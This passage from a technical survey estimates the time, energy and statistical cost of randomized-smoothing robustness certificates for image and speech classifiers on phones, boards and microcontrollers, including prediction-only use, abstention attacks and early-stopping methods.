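The 2021 paper has a similar inconsistency in its results for Caltech-101, a dataset of larger photographs. Ordinary smoothing with ResNet-50 took 159.9 seconds on the desktop CPU, but one passage gives the sample budget as 1,000 and another as 10,000. The correct number is almost certainly 1,000. ResNet-50 does about 100 times as much arithmetic as ResNet-20, so a pass should take very roughly 100 times as long. It takes 82 times as long if the budget was 1,000, but only 8 times as long if it was 10,000. At 160 milliseconds per pass, a certificate with 100,000 passes would take 4.4 hours on that computer, compared with under two minutes on the GPU.

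### Microcontrollers with and without an accelerator

Nobody seems to have published a timing of a complete certificate on a microcontroller, but good timings of single passes exist. MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small devices from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes an image task in which a small ResNet must reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, every test in "single stream" mode measures the latency of one inference at a time. A microcontroller would also run noisy passes one at a time, so multiplying the latency by the sample budget should give a fair estimate of the time for a certificate.

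Plumerai (2022), a company that sells software for running networks on such chips, lists official results for an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core, at 120 MHz. Its own software took 173.2 milliseconds per image, and the other entries took 226.9 to 389.5. These results are from round 1.0 of the benchmark, and MLCommons has since reached round 1.3. With Plumerai's software, 1,000 passes take almost three minutes, and with the slowest entry they take six and a half. The choice of software alone can change the time a certificate takes by a factor of more than two, with no effect on the guarantee.

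An accelerator can reduce the time much further. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) compared a microcontroller's CPU with its neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for the multiplications in neural networks. The NPU was between 7 and more than 125 times faster on moderate to large networks. Dividing the Cortex-M4's 173 milliseconds by 7 and by 125 gives a range of 1.4 to 25 milliseconds per pass. This is a rough estimate, because the ratios may not hold for another chip or for such a small network.

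*Is Low Power Enough?* ran the same ImageNet network, MCUNet-in3, on the STM32N6 and on an Apollo4 Plus, a very low-power microcontroller without an accelerator. A pass took 13.8 milliseconds on the STM32N6 and 4.15 seconds on the Apollo4 Plus, about 300 times as long. MCUNet-in3 is the most accurate ImageNet network that fits on the Apollo4 Plus, with 62.0% accuracy on clean images.

In the table below, the 100,000-pass times for the first three devices are measurements. Everything else is a calculation from the time per pass:

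| Device, network and dataset | Per pass | 100 passes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.92 ms | 0.09 s | 0.9 s | 9 s | 92 s |
| iPhone 11, ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4.8 ms | 0.5 s | 5 s | 48 s | 8 min |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.9 ms | 0.7 s | 7 s | 69 s | 12 min |
| Cortex-M4, MLPerf ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 173 ms | 17 s | 2.9 min | 29 min | 4.8 h |
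| Microcontroller with NPU, MLPerf ResNet, CIFAR-10 (rough estimate) | 1.4–25 ms | 0.1–2.5 s | 1.4–25 s | 14 s–4 min | 2–41 min |
| STM32N6, MCUNet-in3, ImageNet | 13.8 ms | 1.4 s | 14 s | 2.3 min | 23 min |
| Apollo4 Plus, MCUNet-in3, ImageNet | 4.15 s | 6.9 min | 69 min | 11.5 h | 4.8 days |

The table leaves out the pilot sample, which matters only for the 100-pass column.

The calculations for the GPU-equipped Jetson assume that it keeps its speed with small budgets, although 100 passes give it only a small batch. The scaling is safer for the microcontrollers, and a certificate should match a benchmark's conditions more closely than ordinary use does. In *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025), for example, the STM32N6 copies the weights from external flash into internal memory before the measurement starts. A certificate needs this copy only once for all its passes, but a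 device that switches off after classifying each image has to repeat it every time.

### Drawing the noise

The benchmark times do not include the time to generate the noise. Each pass needs 3,072 Gaussian draws for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph, so a certificate with 100,000 passes uses 307 million draws on CIFAR-10 and 15 billion on ImageNet. A GPU can make these draws in parallel, and the times Cohen and colleagues reported already include them.

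Processors normally produce uniform random numbers, in which every value in a range is equally likely, and have to convert them. A common method is the Box-Muller transform, which turns two uniform numbers between 0 and 1, U₀ and U₁, into two independent Gaussian ones:

G₀ = σ√(−2 ln U₀) · sin(2πU₁)

G₁ = σ√(−2 ln U₀) · cos(2πU₁)

The logarithm, square root, sine and cosine are slow compared with the multiplications in a neural network. But if each draw of noise takes 100 processor cycles, which is plausible for a microcontroller, the noise for a CIFAR-10 image takes 2.6 milliseconds on the 120 MHz Cortex-M4. The network takes 173 milliseconds, so the noise adds only 1.5% to the time.

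With an accelerator, generating the noise can take as long as running the network. The CPU in the STM32N6 runs at up to 800 MHz, so the noise for a CIFAR-10 image would take about 0.4 milliseconds, over a quarter of the pass if the NPU really needs only 1.4. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise would take 19 milliseconds, longer than the 13.8 the chip takes to run MCUNet-in3. Networks for microcontrollers often take smaller images, and better code could reduce the number of cycles, but the two times would still be similar. A phone could have the same problem, since a neural processor that finishes a pass in 1 millisecond would need 150 million draws per second to stay busy.

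Ganesan (2024), in *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware*, notes that accelerators without an accompanying CPU, which are typical of low-power equipment, cannot produce Gaussian noise. The thesis compares two ways to supply it. The first is a dedicated Box-Muller circuit, which delivers one random value per clock cycle after start-up. The second is to compute a large set of Gaussian values in advance, store it in memory and read values from random positions. The stored noise needs 23 times less chip area and 40 times less energy than the circuit. The accelerator can also fetch the values while it is still working on the previous layer, which hides much of the delay.

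Ganesan designed this for private training and for networks with an internal noise layer, not for certificates. It would save a lot of work in smoothing, but it weakens the guarantee in two ways. The radius formula requires true Gaussian noise, which a finite set of stored values only approximates. The failure level also holds only if the input was chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who can extract the weights from a device can probably extract its stored noise too, and could then search for an input that gets a larger majority on those draws than it would on fresh noise. Drawing fresh noise for every input avoids both problems.

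The slowest noise generation on record is in the phone paper by Lin, Lou and colleagues. Their whole-number method needs noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a version of the bell curve that takes only evenly spaced values. They drew it with an algorithm from research on data privacy, and report that the noise for one batch of 32-by-32-pixel images took more than three minutes. Their training batches held 256 images, which works out at 0.7 seconds per image. For training, they avoided this delay by drawing the noise in advance, then shuffling and reusing it. At 0.7 seconds per image, fresh noise for a certificate with 100,000 passes would take over 19 hours. The paper's certification times are all under an hour, so they cannot include drawing noise this slowly. A faster sampler should be possible because only a limited number of values occur in practice, but anyone who builds on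 those times should first check how long the noise takes to draw.

### Camera frames and spoken commands

A video camera usually takes 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each. A short spoken command lasts about a second. The following table shows how many passes fit into each period, and the largest radius that a unanimous vote could then certify at α = 0.001. All the figures are calculations from the times per pass above, without a pilot sample or extra time for noise:

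| Device and network | Passes in 33 ms | Largest radius | Passes in 1 s | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 100 | 1.50σ | 3,003 | 2.83σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 36 | 0.94σ | 1,089 | 2.49σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 13 | 0.22σ | 416 | 2.13σ |
| iPhone 11, ResNet-20 | 6 | none | 208 | 1.84σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 4 | none | 144 | 1.68σ |
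| STM32N6, MCUNet-in3 | 2 | none | 72 | 1.33σ |
| Cortex-M4, MLPerf ResNet | 0 | none | 5 | none |

Only the Jetson can certify every frame of a video with a useful radius, and the pilot sample would use some of its passes. The iPhone's CPU and the STM32N6 cannot complete the ten passes that any certificate needs between frames. Every device except the plain Cortex-M4 can produce a certificate within a second, so a few hundred passes could be enough for a device that checks one frame per second, or only frames in which something has moved.

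Networks that recognise spoken commands are smaller than image networks, so they run faster. In the results Plumerai lists, the MLPerf Tiny keyword task takes 71.7 milliseconds on the Cortex-M4, so one second allows 13 passes and a radius of at most 0.22σ. STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) gives more than 48 inferences per second for the STM32U3, a newer low-power microcontroller that also has no accelerator. With 48 passes, the largest radius is 1.11σ. Certifying at 2σ on the STM32U3 would take at least six seconds, which is too long for a voice command that turns on a light.

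The changes such a certificate covers depend on where the device adds the noise. Keyword networks normally receive a compact table of sound features, not the recording itself. Adding noise to that table certifies against changes to the features, but an attacker who plays a sound into the microphone changes the recording. To certify against changes to the recording, the device has to add noise to its values, typically 16,000 per second of speech, and recalculate the features for every pass. The benchmark times don't include this work, so the device would complete fewer passes per second.

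### Heat

A long certification run also takes more time than you would expect from a short test, because processors slow down when they get hot. A phone has no fan, so it can run at full power for only a short time before it lowers its clock speed. A Raspberry Pi 4 also lowers its clock speed when its processor reaches about 80 °C, which can happen within minutes without a heatsink.

Benchmarks rarely run long enough to show a chip slowing down as it heats up. *Is Low Power Enough?*, for instance, averaged its latencies over ten inferences, which take MCUNet-in3 a total of 0.14 seconds on the STM32N6. A certificate with 100,000 passes would take 23 minutes on the same chip. Small microcontrollers produce so little heat that this slowdown hardly matters, but it could matter a lot on a phone. If a phone dropped to half speed after the first minute, a job estimated at eight minutes from a short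 test would take fifteen.

Neither paper that timed plain sampling on small devices mentions temperature, so the eight minutes on the iPhone may include some slowing from heat. With 1,000 passes, the phone would finish in about five seconds, too soon for heat to become a problem unless it had to certify one image after another.

### Energy

No one appears to have published a measurement of the energy that a smoothing certificate uses on a phone, a computer board or a microcontroller. Lin, Lou and colleagues measured only time, as did Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, so the energy has to be estimated by multiplying the time by the device's power draw.

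The table below assumes typical power under sustained load of 3 watts for the phone, 6 for the Raspberry Pi and 15 for the Jetson, whose power limit the user can set. It assumes 50 milliwatts for the Cortex-M4, because MLCommons says typical devices in its benchmark draw less than that during inference. It assumes 200 milliwatts for the STM32N6, which is the accelerator's speed (600 billion operations per second) divided by its efficiency (3 trillion operations per second per watt), as rated by STMicroelectronics. The rest of the chip and any external memory would draw additional power.

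The last column compares the energy with a phone battery of 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules, and with a CR2032 coin cell, which holds about 2,400 joules:

| Device and network | Power | 100 passes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Battery share for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11, ResNet-20 | 3 W | 1.4 J | 14 J | 144 J | 1,440 J | 2.7% of a phone battery |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 15 W | 1.4 J | 14 J | 138 J | 1,380 J | 2.6% of a phone battery |
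| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 6 W | 4.1 J | 41 J | 415 J | 4,150 J | 7.7% of a phone battery |
| Cortex-M4, MLPerf ResNet | 0.05 W | 0.9 J | 9 J | 87 J | 870 J | 36% of a coin cell |
| STM32N6, MCUNet-in3 | 0.2 W | 0.3 J | 3 J | 28 J | 280 J | 11% of a coin cell |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the differences between the numbers of passes are much larger. On the phone, about 37 certificates with 100,000 passes each would drain a full battery. A certificate with 1,000 passes uses 0.03% of the battery, so an app that needs one now and then could ignore the energy use.

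A phone that draws 3 watts while computing certificates continuously empties its battery in five hours, however many passes each certificate takes. The number of passes only determines how many inputs the phone certifies in that time. At the iPhone's speed, it would certify about 3,750 inputs with 1,000 passes each, or about 37 with 100,000.

The large GPU saves time but not energy. An RTX 2080 Ti is rated at 250 watts, so its 15 seconds on a CIFAR-10 image use up to 3,750 joules. The Jetson takes six times as long for the same network and number of passes but uses around a third of the energy. An ImageNet certificate on the GPU uses up to 27,500 joules, about half the energy in a full phone battery. Sending images to a server would therefore spare the phone's battery but probably would not reduce total energy use.

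Newer microcontrollers use less energy per pass. STMicroelectronics reports that the STM32U3 uses just over a sixth of the energy of its STM32L4, the series that includes the Cortex-M4 chip in Plumerai's results. If the same ratio held for the image task, 100,000 passes would use about 6% of a coin cell instead of 36%. The company also states that the STM32U3 draws 245 milliwatts on the keyword task, but the unit is probably wrong, since this is about five times the benchmark's typical maximum and the chip is marketed as low-power.

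An NPU can save even more. In the 2025 comparison of a microcontroller's CPU with its NPU, the NPU used up to 143 times less energy per inference. The researchers subtracted the board's idle power from their measurements. The board still draws that power throughout a certificate that lasts several minutes, so multiplying the net energy per inference by the number of passes underestimates the total.

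A coin cell also cannot deliver its full energy at these power levels. Drawing 50 milliwatts from a 3-volt cell takes 17 milliamps, while manufacturers rate a CR2032's capacity at a current of a small fraction of a milliamp. The STM32N6 would need at least 67 milliamps, more than a coin cell can supply for long, so a product with that chip would need a larger battery.

On a battery-powered sensor, the number of noisy passes per image determines battery life. Suppose a Cortex-M4 classifies one image per hour, ignoring the energy used by the camera and by sleeping between images. With a single ordinary pass per image, a coin cell holds enough energy for about 32 years, so it would fail from age long before it ran out. With 100 noisy passes per image it would last almost four months, and with 1,000 it would last 12 days. With 100,000 it would run out after the second image. Each image would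 also take almost five hours to certify, so the sensor could not keep to its hourly schedule.

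## When is a smoothed prediction enough without a certificate for each input?

A device can return the smoothed classifier's class without proving a radius for the input, and returning only the class takes much less computation. At α = 0.001, 11 noisy passes are enough to return the class if they all agree, while proving a radius of 2σ takes at least 301. A developer can therefore measure robustness once on a server and have the device only predict. The user then knows how robust the classifier is on average, but has no guarantee for any particular input.

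### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues call the cheaper procedure PREDICT:

1. Run n noisy passes and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes and ignore the rest.
3. Calculate the probability that fair coin tosses, one for each of these votes, would split at least this unevenly in either direction.
4. If the probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

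They prove that PREDICT either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's class with probability at least 1 − α. It needs no pilot sample.

The test comes from *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016), which illustrates it with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz, in second place, had 214. If the two had equal support, Trump's share of their 490 votes would behave like the number of heads in 490 fair coin tosses, and a gap at least this large would have a probability of 0.006. We can therefore conclude at the usual 5% level that Trump leads the whole field. The test needs no correction for the number of candidates, even though the poll itself determined which two to compare, as long as it counts uneven splits in both directions.

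Eleven unanimous votes pass at α = 0.001 because eleven fair coin tosses all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or 0.00098. The same votes would certify a radius of only 0.08σ, because the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 0.534.

The table below shows how many votes the leading class needs when only two classes receive any, and how often inputs with different top-class probabilities then get an answer:

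| Passes | Votes needed | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 90% | 31% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18 | 99.9% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 67 | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 553 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

When only two classes receive votes, PREDICT needs at least as many votes for the top class as CERTIFY, which returns a positive radius with 66 or more votes out of 100. PREDICT saves computation because it doesn't have to establish a radius large enough to be useful.

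PREDICT can also return a class when CERTIFY abstains because the votes are scattered over many classes. If the leading class has 40 votes out of 100 and no other class has more than 10, PREDICT returns the leading class, while CERTIFY abstains because that class has less than half the votes. This happens often at high noise levels. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that CERTIFY abstained on 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images with the network from Cohen and colleagues that did best at a radius of 1.0. More passes would hardly have helped, since the budget was already 100,000 passes.

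The test is stricter than necessary for tasks with two classes, such as detecting whether a person is present. Hung and Fithian show that with m classes, α can be raised by a factor of m/(m − 1). With two classes this doubles α, so ten unanimous votes or 66 out of 100 are enough. With ten classes the change is too small to lower either threshold. Horváth and colleagues describe the test as one-sided, which would give the lower thresholds for any number of classes, but the proof by Cohen and colleagues uses a two-sided test.

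### Accuracy and abstentions on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Passes | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

(One sentence in their appendix gives 4% abstentions for 10,000 passes, but the table and the main text give 1%.)

Going from 100 passes to 10,000 increases correct answers by four percentage points and wrong answers by seven. The smoothed classifier gets most of the photographs on which PREDICT abstained with 100 passes wrong. Using 100 passes is therefore nearly as accurate on unaltered images as using 10,000.

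Cohen and colleagues also compared each of PREDICT's answers with the winner of a 100,000-pass vote, the best available estimate of the smoothed classifier's true class. Even with 100 passes, PREDICT returned a different class for 0% of inputs, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

### Measuring robustness on a server

The developer can run CERTIFY on a test set before releasing the product, using a large GPU and the full 100,000 passes per image. For 500 ImageNet photographs, this takes about 15 hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues report. The device then runs only PREDICT, perhaps with 100 passes. Both have to use the same base classifier, noise level and image preprocessing, or the test results apply to a different classifier from the one on the device.

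At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. So for about half of photographs like those in the test set, the smoothed classifier is right and no change smaller than 0.5 can alter its answer. If an attacker makes such a change to one of these photographs, PREDICT will return the correct class or abstain, except with probability α.

The user does not know whether the current photograph belongs to that half, and an answer from PREDICT raises the probability only slightly, from 49% to about 56%. With 100 passes, PREDICT answers on 88% of clean photographs and almost never abstains on those with a radius of 0.5, so about 49 of every 88 answered photographs are both correct and robust at that radius.

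The 49% is an estimate. Some of the server's certificates may be false, and Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this. With 500 images and 99.9% confidence, it lowers the figure to 48%. The choice of test images matters more, because another 500 images could easily have given a result four percentage points higher or lower.

A more serious problem is that the inputs may not resemble the test set. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) distinguish offline certification, which estimates average robustness before release, from online certification, which checks each input at run time. They showed that an attacker could make the offline estimate misleading by adding images with a white square in one corner and a random label to the training data. The added images equaled 1% of the original set. The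 resulting network for handwritten digits was certifiably robust to small changes on 97.2% of ordinary test images, but on only 33.8% of images with the white square. These certifiers calculate bounds layer by layer instead of using noise, but a test on ordinary images would miss such a trigger in a smoothed classifier too.

An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter doesn't need to tamper with the training data. They can search for a photograph on which the smoothed classifier is fragile, and about half of the ImageNet test photographs have no certificate for the correct class at radius 0.5. The 49% guarantee applies to inputs that aren't selected for how robust they are, such as scenes that a camera happens to pass.

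### What a certificate for the received input adds

A per-input certificate does not depend on the test set, and it also covers an input that an attacker has already altered. If an application must withstand any change smaller than ε, and the input it receives has a certified radius of at least ε, no such change can have changed the smoothed classifier's prediction.

A device can use the certificate as an alarm, accepting inputs with a radius of at least ε and treating all others as suspect. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes the same use for a certificate that involves no sampling. That alarm catches every adversarial example with a perturbation of at most ε, but it also flags some harmless inputs, and the model may still misclassify an accepted input. Randomized smoothing relies on sampling, so its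 alarm can also miss an attack, with probability at most α per input.

False alarms would be common, with up to 51% of clean ImageNet photographs failing the check at σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5. The number of passes needed depends on ε. A limit of 1σ takes at least 40 passes plus the pilot sample, so a device that can run 100 passes for a prediction can also check small limits on easy inputs.

An app that sorts holiday photographs can use smoothed predictions alone, because one wrong label does little harm and its user cares mainly about average accuracy. A face-recognition lock should check the certified radius for every input, because an attacker chooses the input and needs to succeed only once.

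### Forcing abstentions inside the certified radius

PREDICT can abstain on an altered input even when the certificate for the original guarantees that the class has not changed. Take a clean input with p_A = 0.99, which has a true radius of 2.33σ. A change of 2σ can lower the winner's probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 2) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 0.63

The smoothed classifier still gives the right class. But with 100 passes, the top class gets 63 votes on average and needs 67 for PREDICT to return it if one other class receives the rest, so PREDICT abstains about 78% of the time. With 1,000 passes it would almost always answer, but the attacker could then move the input further. At a distance of 2.25σ, the top class's probability can be as low as 0.53, and at that probability PREDICT abstains about 92% of the time even with 1,000 passes.

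Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a margin over the others. The number of passes on the device determines the size of the margin. With 100 passes, PREDICT answers at least 99% of the time if p_A is 0.77 or more. Since Φ⁻¹(0.77) is about 0.74, the developer has to subtract 0.74σ from each radius that the server certifies. The reduced radius is the largest change to the input after which the device will still reliably answer.

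The following table applies this to the CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.25. On 55% of test images, the server certifies that such an attack cannot change the correct class. The last column estimates, by interpolating between their published radii, how many images are also sure to get an answer at least 99% of the time:

| Passes on the device | p_A needed | Radius to subtract | Images sure to get an answer |
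|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.74σ | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.23σ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.08σ | 53% |

These are worst-case figures, because they assume that an attack reduces the winner's probability as much as the theorem allows. Real networks usually lose fewer votes, but experiments show the same trend. When *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* tested smoothed networks under attack, accuracy rose with the number of passes because PREDICT abstained less often. In the same paper, training on adversarial examples designed for the smoothed classifier also cut CERTIFY's abstentions on clean images from 29.5% to 5.8% for the networks that did best at a radius of 1.0.

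Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, tested smoothed ImageNet classifiers against three black-box attacks and found that fewer passes gave better protection. Their classifiers always returned the majority class instead of abstaining. With few passes, the answer near a decision boundary changes from one query to the next, which makes the boundary harder for an attacker to locate. The attacks needed changes at least 30 times larger than the certified radius.

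This result gives little assurance for a phone or a sensor, because an attacker who has extracted the weights can average out the randomness by running as many passes as they like on their own computer. They can then prepare an altered input there and show it to the device once.

### What to do after an abstention

The simplest response to an abstention is to return the leading class anyway. In the example with a winner's probability of 0.63, the class with the most votes out of 100 is still the right one about 99% of the time. But an attacker who brings the two classes close to a tie can cause a wrong answer almost half the time, so PREDICT's guarantee no longer holds. A developer who returns the leading class should still report the abstentions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts them when it reports certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. But in its tests against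 attacks, it makes the classifier always return a label, so that an abstention isn't counted as a successful defence.

Handing the input to an ordinary network without noise is riskier, because a small change to the input could both cause the abstention and make the second network misclassify it. Horváth and colleagues built a safer combination, in which a noisy vote also selects which network's prediction to use. If that vote is too close, the system returns a class only when both networks predict it. On ImageNet, one version reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the smoothed network alone, but certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 fell from 42.2% to 28.2%.

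The device can also try again with more passes after an abstention. If it starts with 100 passes and runs 10,000 fresh ones when it abstains, it averages 1,300 passes per photograph at the ImageNet abstention rate of 12%. An attacker who forces an abstention every time raises the average to 10,100, almost eight times as many, and drains the battery faster. Each attempt has its own chance of a false answer, so the developer should halve α if there are two attempts.

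Finally, the device can refuse to act or ask a person. Lorenz and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this too, by triggering so many abstentions that the people who handle them cannot keep up. They give the example of an app store whose staff review every app that its malware detector cannot classify with a guarantee. In a self-driving car, stickers on road signs could force the driver to take over repeatedly. If a phone asks for a PIN when face recognition abstains, a forced abstention delays the owner by only a few seconds.

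## Can sampling stop early without weakening the guarantee?

Many inputs don't need the full sample budget. If the first 50 noisy passes all return the same class, a device that needs only a small radius could stop there. If the votes split evenly between three classes, more passes will not produce a useful certificate. Stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee if the statistical bound accounts for it. It can reduce the average number of passes from 100,000 to a few thousand or even a few hundred, but it does not reduce the worst case.

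### Why repeated checks break the failure level

The guarantee fails if the device runs the passes in batches, recalculates the Clopper-Pearson limit after each batch, and stops once the limit is high enough. The probability that the limit is too high is at most α only for a single check, made after a number of passes that does not depend on the votes. Each extra check adds another chance that a lucky run of votes will produce a false certificate.

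Checking the lower confidence limit repeatedly and stopping as soon as it exceeds one half can raise the chance of a false certificate above α. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of exactly one half, so that any certificate would be false. With α = 0.001, the limit exceeds one half after ten passes only if all ten votes go to the candidate class, which happens with probability 1/1,024, or 0.00098. Otherwise, the device runs four more passes and checks again, this time needing 13 votes out of 14. Ten sequences of votes fail the first check and pass the second, because the single dissenting vote can fall on any of the first ten passes. Each sequence has probability 1/16,384, so the second check adds 0.00061, for a total of 0.0016, although either check alone would stay below 0.001. A device that checks after every pass reaches 0.0022 by the 21st. If it could keep running passes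 indefinitely, it would eventually issue a false certificate with probability 1.

The same problem arises when a device narrowly misses its target after 100,000 passes. As Voráček points out, the device cannot run more passes and test again, because it has already used its whole α.

Stopping early weakens the guarantee only when the decision to stop depends on the votes. If a phone stops because it has run out of time, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit is still valid for the number of passes it has completed.

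### The largest radius or a fixed target

CERTIFY computes the largest radius it can prove. Often a device only has to check whether the radius reaches a fixed target. The alarm in the previous section, for example, accepts an input if its radius is at least ε. This check takes far fewer passes, because the device only has to establish whether p_A is above or below a threshold.

For example, a target radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 requires a p_A of at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69. For an input with p_A = 0.99, 19 unanimous votes are enough to certify the target. The same input has a true radius of 2.33, and certifying a radius within 0.05 of that takes about 50,000 passes. A fixed target also lets the device reject inputs early when they have almost no chance of meeting it.

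In Voráček's tests on one CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, narrowing the range for p_A to a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000 passes on average, while deciding whether the radius reached 0.5 took 531.

### Input-specific sampling

A device that does need the largest radius can still save passes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose a separate budget for each input, so that its radius falls by no more than a set amount, such as 0.05. The method works as follows:

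1. Calculate a table in advance. For each possible vote share, the table lists the fewest passes that certify a radius within 0.05 of the one that 100,000 passes would certify. It does not depend on the network or the dataset, and takes less than a second to calculate.
2. Run a pilot of 1,000 passes on the new input and calculate a range that very probably contains p_A.
3. Look up both ends of the range in the table and take the larger number of passes.
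4. Run the remaining passes and calculate the Clopper-Pearson limit from all the votes, including those from the pilot.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the input-specific method reduced the average number of passes per photograph from 100,000 to about 26,000, and the time for 500 photographs on a desktop GPU from 962 minutes to 250. The average certified radius was 0.958. Giving every photograph 26,000 passes took the same time but gave an average radius of 0.917, and the worst-affected photograph lost 0.35 of its radius. On CIFAR-10, the input-specific method averaged about 22,000 passes.

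The easiest inputs get the most passes. At σ = 1, an input with a unanimous vote needs about 80,000 passes to come within 0.05 of its full-budget radius, while one with p_A = 0.6 needs about 4,000, because the radius rises steeply near p_A = 1. The method therefore preserves large radii but slightly shrinks small ones. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 3.5 was 13.4%, compared with zero for the uniform budget of 26,000 passes. At a radius of 0.5, it was 36.8%, compared with 37.2% for the uniform budget.

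Step 4 is flawed because the pilot votes determine the number of passes and then count towards the result, a mild form of the error described above. The procedure also picks the class from the same votes it counts. The pilot supplies only about 4% of the votes on average, so the effect is probably small, but the failure level is no longer strictly guaranteed. A developer can fix both problems by using the pilot only to choose the class and the budget, and counting only fresh votes. This adds 1,000 passes per input.

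Even with this method, finding the largest radius takes too long on a phone. An iPhone 11 needs 4.8 milliseconds per pass, so 26,000 passes take about two minutes.

### Staged tests

For a fixed target, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, run up to four tests of increasing size. A pilot first picks the class, as in CERTIFY. The device then does the following:

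1. Run 100 fresh passes and calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p_A, using a failure level of α/4. If the limit is high enough for the target radius, stop and certify the input.
2. Calculate an upper limit on p_A from the same votes. If even that is too low for the target, stop and abstain.
3. Otherwise, repeat both checks with 1,000 fresh passes, then 10,000, then 120,000. Abstain if the last stage does not certify the input.

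The guarantee holds because each of the four stages issues a false certificate with probability at most α/4, so the total probability of a false certificate is at most α. An error in the upper limit only causes an unnecessary abstention. The last stage has 120,000 passes instead of 100,000 to make up for its stricter failure level.

These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that finished at each stage, for a noise-trained network at σ = 0.25. The last column is calculated from the reported savings:

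| Target radius | 100 passes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (1σ) | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4,900 |
| 0.75 (3σ) | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 16,900 |

At the smaller radius, the method uses a twentieth of the usual 100,000 passes, and the saving reaches a factor of 55 for an ensemble of ten networks. The method saves less at the larger radius because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. The first two stages cannot certify any input at 3σ, so they can only reject inputs.

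At a target of 0.25, only 3% of the images reach the last stage, but they use about 80% of all the passes.

### Confidence sequences

Staged tests allow only four stopping points, and each stage discards the votes from earlier ones. Voráček removes both restrictions with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a range for p_A after every pass, and with probability at least 1 − α, every range contains the true value. A device can therefore stop after any pass, for any reason, and the current range is still valid.

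One way to construct such a sequence is to recalculate the Clopper-Pearson range each time the number of passes doubles and keep that range until the next doubling. The first update gets a failure level of α/2, the second α/6, and the kth α/(k(k + 1)). These levels never add up to more than α, however long sampling continues. The device can keep all its earlier votes, because adding up the failure levels does not require independent tests. In the experiments, Voráček updated the range after every 10% increase in passes instead of every doubling.

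The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether p_A could equal some value p, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if p were the true value:

- A vote for the candidate class multiplies the money by q/p.
- A vote for any other class multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

Here q is the gambler's current estimate of p_A, which is (H + ½)/(t + 1) after t passes with H votes for the candidate.

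If p is the true value, the money neither grows nor shrinks on average, whatever q is. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. So once the money reaches 1,000, we can rule out p at α = 0.001. For a fixed target radius, the device only has to play the game for the threshold value of p_A. It can certify the input when the money reaches 1,000 and the observed vote share is above the threshold. A developer can calculate in advance how many votes are required after each pass, so a microcontroller only has to compare two whole numbers.

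Being able to stop at any time requires some extra passes. With unanimous votes, the betting method needs 25 passes to certify 0.5σ, compared with 19 for a single Clopper-Pearson check, and 459 instead of 301 to certify 2σ.

### Measured savings on CIFAR-10

Voráček compared both constructions with the staged tests of Horváth and colleagues, using a WideResNet-40-2 trained with noise at σ = 1. Each method had to decide whether an image's certified radius reached a given target. Voráček then repeated the experiment after retraining the network. These are the average numbers of passes per image:

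| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network: staged tests | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
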